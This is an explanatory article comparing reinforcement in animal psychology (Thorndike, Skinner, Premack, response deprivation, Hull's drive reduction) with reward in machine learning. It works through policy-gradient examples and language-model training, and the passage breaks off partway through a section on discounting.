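# How animal reinforcement differs from reward in machine learning

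## What do "reinforcement" and "reward" mean in psychology and in machine learning?

In psychology, reinforcement is the process by which an event that follows a behaviour makes that behaviour more frequent. A rat that gets a food pellet each time it presses a lever presses it more often, and psychologists call the pellet a reinforcer. In machine learning, reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each action or for the whole attempt, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Computer scientists have used these methods to train programs that play board games and steer robots, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots.

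Computer scientists borrowed the terms "reinforcement" and "reward" from psychology. "Reinforcement" entered the study of learning with the 1927 English translation of a book on conditioned reflexes by the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, and engineers were using it for trial-and-error machines by the 1960s. Computer scientists also borrowed an analogy, in which the network takes the place of the rat and a number takes the place of the food pellet. How well the analogy holds depends on what each field means by its terms, and those meanings differ slightly.

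### Reinforcement in the study of animals

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike began the experimental work with his 1898 dissertation, for which he shut cats in boxes with trick latches. A cat would paw and claw until it hit the latch by accident. Over repeated trials it wasted fewer movements, and eventually it opened the door straight away. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) summarized his findings as the law of effect. Under this law, responses that bring an animal satisfaction in a situation become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely when it recurs, while those that bring discomfort become less firmly connected and less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

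Thorndike defined satisfaction by what the animal does, rather than by what it feels. A state of affairs is satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to reach it or keep it. One of the conditions he attached to the law was timing. He imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would learn most quickly to escape from the one-second box, and would almost certainly never form the habit of escaping from the five-hundred-second box.

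Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that in Thorndike's law the satisfaction was not part of what the cat learned. The cat learned a bond between a situation and a movement, and the satisfaction stamped that bond in, as a catalyst speeds a reaction without ending up in the product. On this account, the cat becomes more inclined to make that movement in that box, but it does not come to expect anything or connect the latch with the idea of food or freedom.

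Thorndike later gave up the half of the law that said punishment weakens a response. Around 1930 he let chicks choose among three alleys. One led to a minute in a large compartment with other chicks and grain on the floor, and the other two led to thirty seconds of confinement in a small space. The reward strengthened the choice that led to it, but confinement hardly weakened the choices that led there. Experiments in which he told people that their guesses were "right" or "wrong" gave the same result, so he concluded that punishment does far less to weaken a response than reward does to strengthen one. Hearst doubts that the test was fair, because half a minute alone is mild compared with a minute of freedom, food and company, and because Thorndike left out the trials on which a chick fresh from confinement was reluctant to enter any alley. Later work showed that punishment can weaken behaviour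 quite effectively if it is severe enough.

B. F. Skinner, who continued the puzzle-box line of research from the 1930s, dropped satisfaction from the account. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he wrote that "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces". To find out whether an event is a reinforcer, an experimenter counts how often an animal makes a response, arranges for the event to follow that response, and counts again. If the response has become more frequent, the event is a reinforcer for that animal under those conditions. Skinner rejected the charge that this definition is circular. He called it positive reinforcement when the event is the arrival of something, such as food or water, and negative reinforcement when it is the removal of something, such as a loud noise or an electric shock. Both make behaviour more frequent, so negative reinforcement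 is not punishment, although people often use the phrase that way. Punishment means presenting the shock or taking away the food.

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* explains that Skinner separated behaviour that a stimulus elicits from behaviour that an animal emits without any trigger an observer can identify. A dog's salivation at the taste of food is an elicited reflex, while a rat's lever press is emitted. Psychologists speak of reinforcement in both settings. When Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome and then got food, the food reinforced their salivation to the sound, even though it arrived whatever the dogs did. Reinforcement learning in machines more closely resembles Skinner's experiments, where the food depended on what the animal had done.

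In psychology, primary reinforcers are events that reinforce behaviour without any earlier learning, such as food, water, sexual contact and relief from pain. Secondary or conditioned reinforcers, such as money, become reinforcing through their connection with primary reinforcers. Some things therefore already reinforce an animal's behaviour before its first training session, and the experimenter has to discover what they are.

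Saying that a reward "strengthens" behaviour is a little vague. It certainly means that the behaviour becomes more common, but it might also mean that the animal settles on fewer variants of it. For example, a rat that once pressed a lever with either paw or its nose might end up pressing it only one way. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) separates these two ideas and describes mixed evidence for the narrowing. Some studies find that variants drop out, while others find that even dominant behaviours continue to become more and less frequent over time.

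Strengthening a response also differs from motivating it. A hungry rat may run down an alley faster than a well-fed rat that knows the alley just as well, and a meal will remove the difference. Psychologists call hunger in this role a drive, an internal state that energises behaviour and changes what is rewarding. The smell of food can energise a rat too. Neither effect counts as reinforcement unless it leaves a lasting change in what the animal does. Thorndike made much the same distinction. In listing the reasons why an animal might respond differently to the same situation on two occasions, he put hunger, fatigue and sleep among the temporary changes and learning among the more permanent ones. A single pellet can both motivate and reinforce, and the everyday word "reward" does not distinguish the two, since it can mean the thing an animal likes, the thing it is working for, or the thing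 that changed its habits.

### Reward in machine learning

People began designing machines that learn by trial and error almost as soon as there were computers. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" that filled gaps in its own instructions at random, made the guesses permanent when it received a pleasure signal and cancelled them when it received a pain signal. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, with one box for each position in the game. Each box held coloured beads, one colour for every possible move. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead from it at random and made the move matching its colour. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes that had been used, or removed beads from them, depending on the result. Moves that led to wins came to dominate their boxes.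 This process is much like the law of effect, although no one assumes that the matchboxes want to win.

Michie's matchbox machine illustrates the modern terms. A *state* is the situation the learner faces, here the position on the board. An *action* is what the learner does in that state, here a move. The *reward* is a single number, positive, negative or zero, which here depends on the result of the game. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, here the mixture of beads in all the boxes. Modern systems usually replace the boxes with a neural network, which takes in a description of the state and outputs a probability for every action. The network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities, and training the network means changing its parameters.

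Rewards can come at every step or only at the end, so researchers also need a word for the total. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on, usually with a discount on later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes three steps from now adds about 0.73 to the return. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, explains that theorists first introduced this discount to keep the sum finite, and that it also fits the preference of people and animals for earlier rewards. Thorndike had a different effect of delay in mind with his slow boxes. Discounting makes a later reward worth less to the learner, whereas the cat at the five-hundred-second door would fail to learn because it turned the button too long before the door opened.

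In Skinner's usage, an experimenter can call a food pellet a reinforcer only after behaviour has changed. In machine learning, a programmer specifies the reward before training starts, and it remains the reward even if the program learns nothing from it. The programmer can also read the reward's value directly, while a researcher who models a rat as a maximiser of reward has to guess what the reward is. Niv observes that when an animal departs from the behaviour that is optimal under such a model, the cause may be a limit on what its brain can compute, or the animal may be optimising something other than what the model assumed.

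Reinforcement learners also differ in what they store. A *model-based* learner stores a model of its environment, which records where each action leads and what reward follows, and it chooses actions by predicting their consequences. A *model-free* learner has no such model. It may store a value for each state or action, which estimates the return that will follow, or it may store only a policy. Many model-free methods adjust their values using a reward prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the learner expected. Niv explains that a model-free learner doesn't need to know how its environment works, because each visit to a state provides a new sample of what happens there.

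Suppose that a left turn and then a right turn in a maze lead to a box with 4 units of food, and that the best box down the other branch holds 3. After enough runs, both model-based and model-free learners go left. Someone then cuts the 4 units to 1 and puts the learner directly into that box, so that it discovers the change without running the maze. A model-based learner can turn right on its next run, because it plans using the new amount. A model-free learner still goes left, and has to repeat the old route, possibly many times, before the lower reward changes its estimate for the first turn. A single learner can also combine the two methods.

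### One policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, and they are the usual choice when developers train language models on reward. The basic update is:

change in parameters = step size × (return − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient at the end is the direction of parameter change that most rapidly increases the probability of the action just taken. The sign of the bracketed term determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size affects how far they move. The action becomes more probable if the return exceeds the baseline, which is often the average of recent returns, and less probable if the return falls short. The step size scales every update.

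A simple example is a policy with two actions, A and B, and one parameter, called a logit, for each. The policy converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. When both logits are 0, each action has a probability of 0.50. If the policy picks A, the gradient for A's logit is one minus the probability of A, which is 0.5, and the gradient for B's logit is minus the probability of B, which is −0.5. With a step size of 1, a return of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, A's logit changes by 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and B's changes by −0.25. The probability of A is then *e*^0.25 / (*e*^0.25 + *e*^−0.25), or about 0.62.

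If we repeat the calculation from the start with a baseline of 1, the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. Neither logit changes, even though the policy took the same action and got the same reward.

Under Skinner's test, a reward of 1 in that single event would count as a reinforcer with one baseline but not with the other. This discrepancy mostly disappears over a longer run. Suppose B always returns 0. The table shows all four cases, each starting with both logits at 0 and using a step size of 1.

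| Baseline | Action taken | Return | Change in A's logit | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 1 | +0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | B | 0 | +0.25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | B | 0 | +0.5 | 0.73 |

At the start, the policy picks A and B equally often, so the average change in A's logit is 0.25 under either baseline. With a baseline of 1, the policy learns only on trials when it picks B and gets no reward. In general, any baseline that does not depend on the action taken leaves the average update unchanged and affects only how much individual updates vary around it. An experimenter who counted choices over many trials would therefore see A become more frequent in both cases.

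In the table, B became less likely every time the policy tried it, even though its reward was zero and never negative. If the programmer added 1,000 to every return and to the baseline, the updates would be identical. Zero therefore doesn't separate good rewards from bad ones, and it is a mistake to read a positive reward as a treat and a negative one as a slap. The update is also symmetrical, so a return 0.5 below the baseline changes the policy exactly as strongly as one 0.5 above it, in the opposite direction. Thorndike's original law of effect had a similar symmetry, but he later withdrew the half that said discomfort weakens a response.

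In another respect, the formula is closer to Thorndike's account than to most people's picture of a trained animal. The return only multiplies a change to the policy. The policy need not take the return as an input or predict it, just as Thorndike's cat need not expect food. Some systems do predict returns, but they can do so in a separate part. In the actor/critic design that Niv describes, a "critic" estimates values and an "actor" selects actions. The actor receives only the critic's error signal and no direct information about the outcomes of its actions.

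### How developers train a language model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage has no reward, because the model is given the right answer instead of a score. Each update makes the token that actually came next more probable. Developers usually then train the model in the same way on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning comes after that. The model writes responses to prompts, and a grader scores them. For matters of taste, the grader is often a second network, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to give higher scores to the sort people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can be an automatic check of whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. In the terms above, the state is the text so far, the action is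 the next token, and the reward is commonly one number for the whole response. A policy-gradient update then makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring ones less probable. One common baseline is the average score of several responses to the same prompt. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and three out of eight attempts at a problem pass, the baseline is 0.375, so each pass is 0.625 above it and each failure is 0.375 below. If all eight pass, the model learns nothing from that problem, as in the two-action example with a baseline of 1.

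### Three levels of comparison

A rat and a language model could resemble each other in their behaviour (what they do and how it changes when rewards change), their algorithm (the quantities they store and the rule for updating them), or the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm (neurons or computer chips). Niv uses a similar scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, but its top level is the problem a system has to solve rather than the system's behaviour.

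Learners that are similar at one of these levels can differ at the others. The two learners in the maze behaved identically until the food changed, though only one was planning. Niv notes that different learning processes can produce similar choices, so she considers evidence from the brain essential for deciding between theories of how an animal learns. Learners can also share an algorithm but differ in mechanism. Michie's procedure, for example, gives the same player whether someone carries it out with beads or with code. And a single computer can run both a model-based learner and a model-free one on the same chips.

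Knowing a learner's update rule isn't enough to predict what it will do after training. Its behaviour also depends on the policy it began with, the actions it happened to try and the rewards it got for them. For example, the same rule that moved two logits from 0 to 0.25 and −0.25 can also train a language model with billions of parameters.

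## What makes something a reinforcer?

One objection to Skinner's definition is that it makes explanations circular. If a reinforcer is whatever makes the behaviour before it more frequent, then saying that a rat presses a lever more because food reinforced the pressing seems to mean only that the rat presses more because it presses more. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, raised the same objection to Thorndike, arguing that he had never measured satisfaction apart from the learning it was supposed to explain. To answer the objection, psychologists needed a way to predict what would reinforce a behaviour.

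### Meehl's answer to the charge of circularity

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, argued that Skinner's definition of a reinforcer is not circular in either of the usual senses. It doesn't rely on the word it defines, because an experimenter can count lever presses without knowing anything about reinforcers. And Meehl knew of no one who had tried to prove the law of effect by assuming it. But he admitted that no observation would ever count against the law if psychologists could call whatever followed a response a reinforcer whenever the response became more frequent. Something always follows a response, even if it is only the feel of the animal's own movement.

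To show that they do not reason like this, Meehl imagined a scientist from Mars who has never felt hunger or pleasure watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat turns left and right about equally often at first, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists everything that happens only when the rat turns right. The rat twists its body to the right, ends up closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, enters a box with knots in its wood, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and discovers that only the seeds make much difference. It then finds that seeds also strengthen chain pulling, lever pressing and marble rolling.

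This last discovery makes the law testable. If seeds reinforce right turns, Meehl expects them to reinforce any other response that a rat can learn. He called the claim that all reinforcers carry over in this way the Weak Law of Effect. Once an experimenter has shown that seeds reinforce turns in a maze, he can use them to explain learning in other situations. Meehl's Strong Law adds that animals learn no response without such a reinforcer.

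Meehl knew of exceptions to the Weak Law. He thought it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food, because the cat would eat the liver first. He didn't think exceptions were serious as long as psychologists could predict them. But they turned out to be common. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan point out in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (1991) that a toy may reinforce one child's behaviour but not another's, or not the same child's the next day. The Weak Law was therefore false as Meehl stated it, but it wasn't circular, because experiments could refute it.

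### Premack's principle

In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, Premack (1959) proposed that psychologists should compare activities instead of sorting objects into reinforcers and non-reinforcers. When a rat presses a lever for food pellets, the two activities are lever pressing and eating. The experimenter first measures how much the rat does of each when it can do either freely. Premack's principle is that an activity will reinforce another if, and only if, the animal does it at a higher rate when both are free. On this view, food reinforces lever pressing because a hungry rat eats at a higher rate than it presses levers, not because eating keeps it alive.

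The principle also avoids circularity, because the experimenter measures both rates before training begins. If an animal does A more than B, and B more than C, then B should reinforce C but not A. Whether B is a reinforcer therefore depends on the activity that has to come before it, which Meehl's law rules out.

Premack's first example came from a single Cebus monkey, a species with a strong tendency to handle objects. In 90-minute sessions with one device at a time, the monkey opened a hinged door about 100 times and pressed a lever about 50 times. Premack then gave it both devices and locked one. When each lever press unlocked the door for one opening, the monkey pressed the lever about 120 times a session. When it had to open the door to unlock the lever, it opened the door about 80 times, no more than before. Premack acknowledged that the second arrangement might have failed for another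 reason, because the monkey seldom pressed the lever straight after opening the door. In later experiments with monkeys, he found that access to a device reinforced the use of some devices but not others, though most of the support came from one monkey.

Premack also tested a class of 33 first-graders, whose average age was 6.7. Each child spent 15 minutes with a pinball machine and a dispenser that supplied one small chocolate at a time. He called the 20 children who played more times than they ate chocolates "manipulators", and the other 13, including three who had tied, "eaters". Three or four days later, the children came back for another 15 minutes. Half of each group now had to eat a chocolate before each play, and the other half had to play before each chocolate.

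| Group | What the child had to do | Average increase over the first session |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | Eat in order to play | 25.5 more chocolates |
| Manipulators | Play in order to eat | 5 more chocolates |
| Eaters | Play in order to eat | 9.4 more plays |
| Eaters | Eat in order to play | 2 more plays |

Pinball had reinforced eating in the children who preferred pinball, and chocolate had reinforced playing pinball in the others. One child who ate 81 more chocolates than before raised the first average a lot, but the medians for the manipulators, 19 and 4, differ in the same direction. The experimenter had to help, because many children fiddled with the locked machine or stood by the empty dish. He reminded them that there were two games and, if that failed, wondered aloud what would happen if they tried the other one. He stopped helping once a child had made the connection.

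In *Reversing the reinforcement contingencies of eating and keypecking behaviors*, Sawisch and Denny (1973) used pigeons that already pecked a key at a high, steady rate. When the pigeons had to eat freely available grain to get access to the key, they gradually ate more grain.

In 1962 Premack reported that he could reverse the reinforcement relation between drinking and running in rats. His later essay *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom* describes the method. Rats with plenty of food and water spent more time running in a wheel than drinking. Premack locked the wheel and unlocked it only after a rat had licked a water tube for a certain time. The rats drank three to four times as much as before, and their drinking fell back when it no longer unlocked the wheel. When Premack made the rats mildly thirsty, they spent more time drinking than running, and they ran more than usual if they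 had to run to get water.

Premack extended the principle to punishment, predicting that forcing an animal to perform a less probable activity would punish a more probable one that led to it. With his student James Terhune, he tested mildly thirsty rats that were most likely to drink, less likely to run and least likely to press a lever. A motorized wheel forced the rats to run whenever they pressed the lever or drank. They pressed more and drank less, so the same forced running reinforced pressing and punished drinking.

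### The response deprivation condition

A schedule sets how much of one activity an animal must do to earn a given amount of another. Premack usually set this at one for one, such as one lever press for each door opening, and his principle gave no rule for choosing any other schedule. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan regard such a rule as the missing piece of his account. In 1974, Timberlake and his colleague Allison proposed that an activity becomes reinforcing when a schedule keeps the animal from doing it as much as it would freely choose to. They called this condition response deprivation.

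Suppose that I units of the required activity earn C units of the other activity. When both are free, the animal does O_I units of the first and O_C units of the second in a session. If it keeps doing O_I units under the schedule, it meets the requirement O_I / I times and earns C units each time. It is short of its usual amount if

C × O_I / I < O_C

Multiplying both sides by I and dividing them by C × O_C gives the condition in its usual form:

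I / C > O_I / O_C

When this holds, the animal must do more of the first activity to get back towards its usual amount of the second, and the theory predicts that it will. The experimenter can measure the two activities in different units, as long as the unit for each stays the same throughout. For example, a teacher could count arithmetic problems for one activity and minutes of drawing for the other.

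For example, take a rat that runs for 100 seconds and drinks for 200 seconds in a session when it has free access to both. The table gives the predictions for four schedules.

| Schedule | I / C | O_I / O_C | What the usual amount of the required activity earns | Does Premack predict reinforcement? | Does response deprivation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s of drinking earns 10 s of running | 3 | 2 | 67 s of running (usual 100 s) | No | Yes |
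| 10 s of drinking earns 10 s of running | 1 | 2 | 200 s of running (usual 100 s) | No | No |
| 10 s of running earns 10 s of drinking | 1 | 0.5 | 100 s of drinking (usual 200 s) | Yes | Yes |
| 10 s of running earns 30 s of drinking | 0.33 | 0.5 | 300 s of drinking (usual 200 s) | Yes | No |

The theories make different predictions for the first and last schedules. In the first, the rat would have to drink for 300 seconds to earn its usual 100 seconds of running. It will probably compromise by drinking more and running less than usual. Running then reinforces drinking, even though the rat drinks twice as much as it runs when it is free to choose. In the last schedule, the rat can get more water than it wants without running more than usual, so according to the theory, it has no reason to run more.

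In the second schedule, the rat's usual drinking would earn it twice its usual running. If the rat can leave the wheel when it has run enough, the schedule shouldn't change how much it drinks. If the rat has to use up all the running it earns, Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan predict that it will drink less, so running would punish drinking.

Premack's results follow as a special case. His monkey's free rates were 50 lever presses and 100 door openings. When each opening required one press, I / C was 1 and O_I / O_C was 0.5, so the schedule deprived the monkey of the door. When each press required one opening, I / C was still 1 but O_I / O_C was 2, so the schedule did not deprive the monkey of the lever. A one-for-one schedule can deprive an animal only of the more probable activity, so the two theories make the same predictions about reinforcement in this case.

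### How the condition fared in experiments

To distinguish between the theories, experimenters had to change only the terms of the schedule. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967) had already worked out a version of the condition, which they called response suppression, and tested it on people who could press a bar or turn a wheel. Marmaroff (1972) measured how much six rats ran and drank freely, then required them to run to drink. The rats ran more whether drinking or running had been the more probable activity beforehand, although Premack's principle predicts an increase only when drinking was more probable.

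Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a 1979 experiment that reversed the relation between running and eating in rats by changing only the terms of the schedule, not how hungry the rats were. The rats ran more when the schedule restricted food relative to running, and ate more when it restricted running relative to food. Premack had made his rats thirsty to get his reversal, so thirst could have explained it.

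Konarski and colleagues found the same kind of effect in classrooms. In an experiment they published in 1980, children with free access to colouring and simple arithmetic did far more colouring. The researchers then set a schedule under which the children's usual amount of colouring would earn less than their usual amount of arithmetic. The children coloured more to get access to the arithmetic problems. In a later experiment, special-education pupils could do arithmetic or write, and either activity could reinforce the other, depending on which one the schedule restricted.

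Premack himself had found evidence that fits this account. He gave thirsty rats a schedule that kept running and drinking in the same ratio as when both were freely available. The rats repeatedly ran and then drank. Drinking was a known reinforcer for thirsty rats, and it followed running closely enough for the law of effect to apply, but without a shortage of drinking, the rats did not run more than before.

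A defender of Premack could reply that session totals hide changes from one minute to the next. A rat may drink more than it runs over an hour, but if a schedule has kept it off the wheel, it may be more likely to run than to drink by the time running serves as the reinforcer. Premack developed his theory in this direction. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan answer that the revised versions either make wrong predictions or restate response deprivation in other terms.

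The newer theory also handles timing poorly, because its formula contains only totals. In one experiment, a schedule limited rats to shorter bursts of drinking than usual but still let them reach their usual totals of drinking and running. They reached both totals but drank faster in the first half of the hour, so something besides the totals evidently mattered to them. Timberlake later revised the theory to include disrupted patterns of behaviour and to allow for animals resisting some departures from their usual behaviour more than others. The simple condition also predicts only the direction of a change in behaviour, not its size.

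The formula also depends on free amounts that can be hard to measure. They hold only for the circumstances in which the experimenter measured them, and teachers and therapists often guess them instead. The formula is least helpful when one of the amounts is zero. If a rat never presses a lever, O_I is 0, and any schedule that makes food depend on pressing satisfies the condition. But a rat that never presses will never earn the food, so the experimenter has to get it to press first.

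Neither theory explains why an animal runs or drinks as much as it does. Premack explicitly takes the free rates of these activities as given, and his rule applies the same way whether hunger, sweetness or room temperature produced them.

### How a fixed reward differs

In simple reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each event, such as 1 for every second an agent spends running. The number doesn't depend on how much the agent would have run without the reward.

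Suppose a simulated rat starts with a policy that makes it drink twice as often as it runs, like the rat in the table, and the programmer sets every reward to 0. Locking the wheel until the simulated rat has drunk for 30 seconds will not teach it to drink more. Every return and their average are 0, so the policy-gradient update is also 0 and does nothing to restore running to its earlier frequency. A real rat under the same schedule should drink more, although no one has added a reward.

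Suppose the program receives a reward of 1 for each second of running and 0 for each second of drinking. If it explores enough to discover that drinking unlocks the wheel, it will learn to drink more under both of the schedules that require drinking, although ten seconds of running for ten of drinking is a better rate than ten for thirty. For the real rat, response deprivation predicts more drinking only under the ten-for-thirty schedule, because the ten-for-ten schedule already provides more running than the rat would choose. A fixed reward per second stays the same however much the program has already run, but a programmer can imitate the rat by including the amount of recent running in the state and making the reward depend on it.

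In psychology, "baseline" means how much of an activity an animal does when nothing depends on it, while in machine learning it can mean an average of returns. What a program already does can still affect its learning through that average, so it learns nothing from a reward that it receives on every attempt. The reward itself has not changed, however, and if the program starts to fail on some attempts, its successes will again score above average and become more probable.

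Fixed rewards in machine learning fit Meehl's Weak Law, which says that a reinforcer works across situations, better than animal reinforcers do. The same number can strengthen a chess move, a robot's step or a word in a sentence, and nothing in the policy-gradient formula corresponds to a hungry cat eating liver.

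## How does an animal's need change what rewards it?

Premack got his rats to run for water by making them mildly thirsty, but his principle doesn't explain why thirst has this effect. The American psychologist Clark Hull had already proposed in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that food and water reinforce behaviour because they reduce a bodily need.

### Hull's drive-reduction theory

Hull's central term was "drive". The psychologist Robert Woodworth borrowed the word from mechanics, where it means the supply of energy that puts a machine in motion (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). In Hull's theory, a need such as a lack of food creates a drive, which energises whatever the animal has learned to do. If the drive falls soon after a response, the habit of making that response becomes stronger.

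Hull combined habit and drive by multiplying them:

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

Suppose training has given a rat a habit strength of 0.5 for pressing a lever. With a drive of 40, its tendency to press is 0.5 × 40, or 20. A meal that cuts the drive to 4 cuts the tendency to 2, but the habit strength stays the same, so the rat will press again when it is hungry. Training also makes more difference to the tendency when the rat is hungry. Raising the habit strength to 0.8 adds 12 to the hungry rat's tendency to press, but only 1.2 to the fed rat's.

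Hull's theory also offered an answer to Postman's charge of circularity. A physiologist can establish that a rat lacks water without watching what it learns, so the theory predicts which events will reinforce the rat's behaviour. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes Hull's theory as the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, and revives it in mathematical form.

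### Rewards that meet no need

In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that rats preferred a saccharin solution to water and would learn a maze to get it. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. If Hull was right, it should not be a primary reinforcer, because it meets no need.

Sheffield and Roby's hungry rats kept responding for saccharin, and in a later experiment, rats with access to saccharin for 165 days in a row liked it as much at the end as at the start. These results are evidence against one possible defense of Hull, that sweetness was only a conditioned reinforcer because sweet foods had relieved the rats' hunger in the past. A conditioned reinforcer should lose its power when the reward it was paired with no longer follows, as money would if shops stopped accepting it.

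Monkeys will work just to look at something. In 1953 Robert Butler showed that rhesus monkeys could learn a discrimination task with a view as their only reward. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* describes an experiment that Butler and Harry Harlow published a year later, in which monkeys in dimly lit quarters quickly learned to solve puzzles to get access to a door that looked out on the next room. The sight of a toy train was a strong incentive, and the sight of a bowl of fruit was a weaker one. In *Visual exploration as reinforcement of conditioned bar-pressing responses of monkeys* (1961), Moon used a view to reinforce bar pressing.

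Hull's followers could have added a drive to explore, which seeing a view would reduce. But unlike for hunger, they had no physiological measure of such a drive. The only evidence for it would have been the behavior it was meant to explain, that monkeys work for views, so the theory would have been circular after all. Woodworth himself did not think that animals need a bodily deficit to become active, and in 1918 he counted exploration as part of their "native equipment".

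### Food and water that bypass the mouth

Saccharin has a taste but meets no need. In 1952, Neal Miller and Marion Kessen tested the opposite case, food without taste, by putting milk directly into the stomachs of hungry rats. The rats learned to make a response that led to the milk, so food could reward them even when they didn't taste it. Rats that drank the milk normally learned faster.

Miller and Kessen thought that both results supported Hull. Although the milk is equally nourishing either way, drinking it may have been the better reward because it reduced the hunger drive more. Related experiments measured rats' hunger after 14 cc of milk by how much more they would drink or how hard they would work for food. Milk in the stomach reduced their hunger, and the same amount by mouth reduced it further.

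Later experiments were harder to reconcile with the theory. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, describes Holman's attempt in the 1960s to repeat a finding that rats press a bar for liquid food pumped into their stomachs. Holman failed at first, then realised that the original experimenters had refrigerated the food and pumped it through a tube in the nose, so the rats could feel the cold in their throats. When he used warm food or a tube that bypassed the throat, few rats pressed, and those that did licked and gnawed the bar as if they were eating it. With a retractable bar, which gave them little chance to lick, they did not press for the food. They did press if a weak saccharin solution came with it, although they would not press for that solution alone. Holman concluded that food in the stomach probably does not reinforce bar pressing directly,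 but makes the accompanying sensations in the mouth more reinforcing.

Food in the stomach can also be rewarding without hunger. Sclafani and a colleague gave rats unlimited food and paired one flavour with infusions of a carbohydrate into the stomach. The rats came to choose that flavour 96 per cent of the time. In later work from his laboratory, hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a glucose substitute that provided no energy, but not a flavour paired with fructose, which did provide energy. Sclafani thinks a gut sensor that binds glucose but not fructose is responsible. These results count against Hull, because the mice learned from a chemical that usually accompanies energy rather than from the energy itself.

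### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin describe the state of the body as a list of quantities, such as blood glucose and temperature, each with a setpoint, the level that is best for the animal. Drive is the distance between the body's current state and its setpoints. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

In a simple version with only one need, drive is the square of the deficit. One unit of food then has these values:

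| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same food is worth less as the animal eats, and it becomes a punishment once the animal is full. A meal can also be too big. At a deficit of 2, two units of food are worth 4, three are worth 3, and four are worth nothing, because four units would leave the animal as far above its setpoint as it was below. Some other models multiply the amount of food by the animal's need, so in them more food is always better for a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing which prediction is right.

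Squaring the deficit also makes an animal cautious. At a deficit of 10, a guaranteed 5 units of food give a reward of 10² − 5² = 75. An even chance of 10 units or nothing gives a reward of either 100 or 0, which averages 50, although the expected amount of food is the same.

For an animal with several needs, the general formula is

drive = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where each d is the distance of one quantity from its setpoint, and n and m are numbers that the modeller chooses. When both are 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, and one need can reduce the value of meeting another. Take an animal with a food deficit of 3 and no thirst. A unit of food cuts its drive from 3 to 2, so its reward is 1. If it also has a water deficit of 4, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the same food cuts it only to √(4 + 16), or about 4.47. Thirst has reduced the value of the food by almost half.

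Keramati and Gutkin explain the mouth's role in reward by assuming that an animal estimates what food or water will do for it, largely from taste and smell, and calculates reward from that estimate. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the estimate too high. They use the same idea to explain a 1969 experiment by David McFarland. He trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, then disconnected it and made a yellow key deliver water into the mouths of some birds and directly into the stomachs of others. The birds that could taste the water switched to the yellow key until they had drunk enough. The others did not switch, although water satisfied thirst equally by either route. In the model, reward depends on the bird's estimate, even though its thirst depends on the water it actually receives.

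This assumption fits McFarland's birds better than it fits some of the experiments with stomach tubes. Keramati and Gutkin cite Miller and Kessen to argue that food can fail to be rewarding when it bypasses the mouth, but Miller and Kessen's rats did learn when fed that way. The model could include signals from the gut in the estimate, which would also account for the results from Sclafani's mice. But unless researchers can measure the estimate separately, they could explain any reward the animal doesn't need as a mistaken estimate of its need.

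For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that doesn't depend on need. If the bonus is 3, a unit of food is worth 2 instead of −1 to a full animal, so the animal keeps eating. Their theory doesn't explain Butler's monkeys because, as they acknowledge, it does not yet cover rewards such as novelty and company, which have no known setpoint.

### Why discounting matters

Without discounting, an animal that maximised this kind of reward would have no reason to eat promptly. If D₀ is its drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are its drives after each of three steps, its total reward is

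(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

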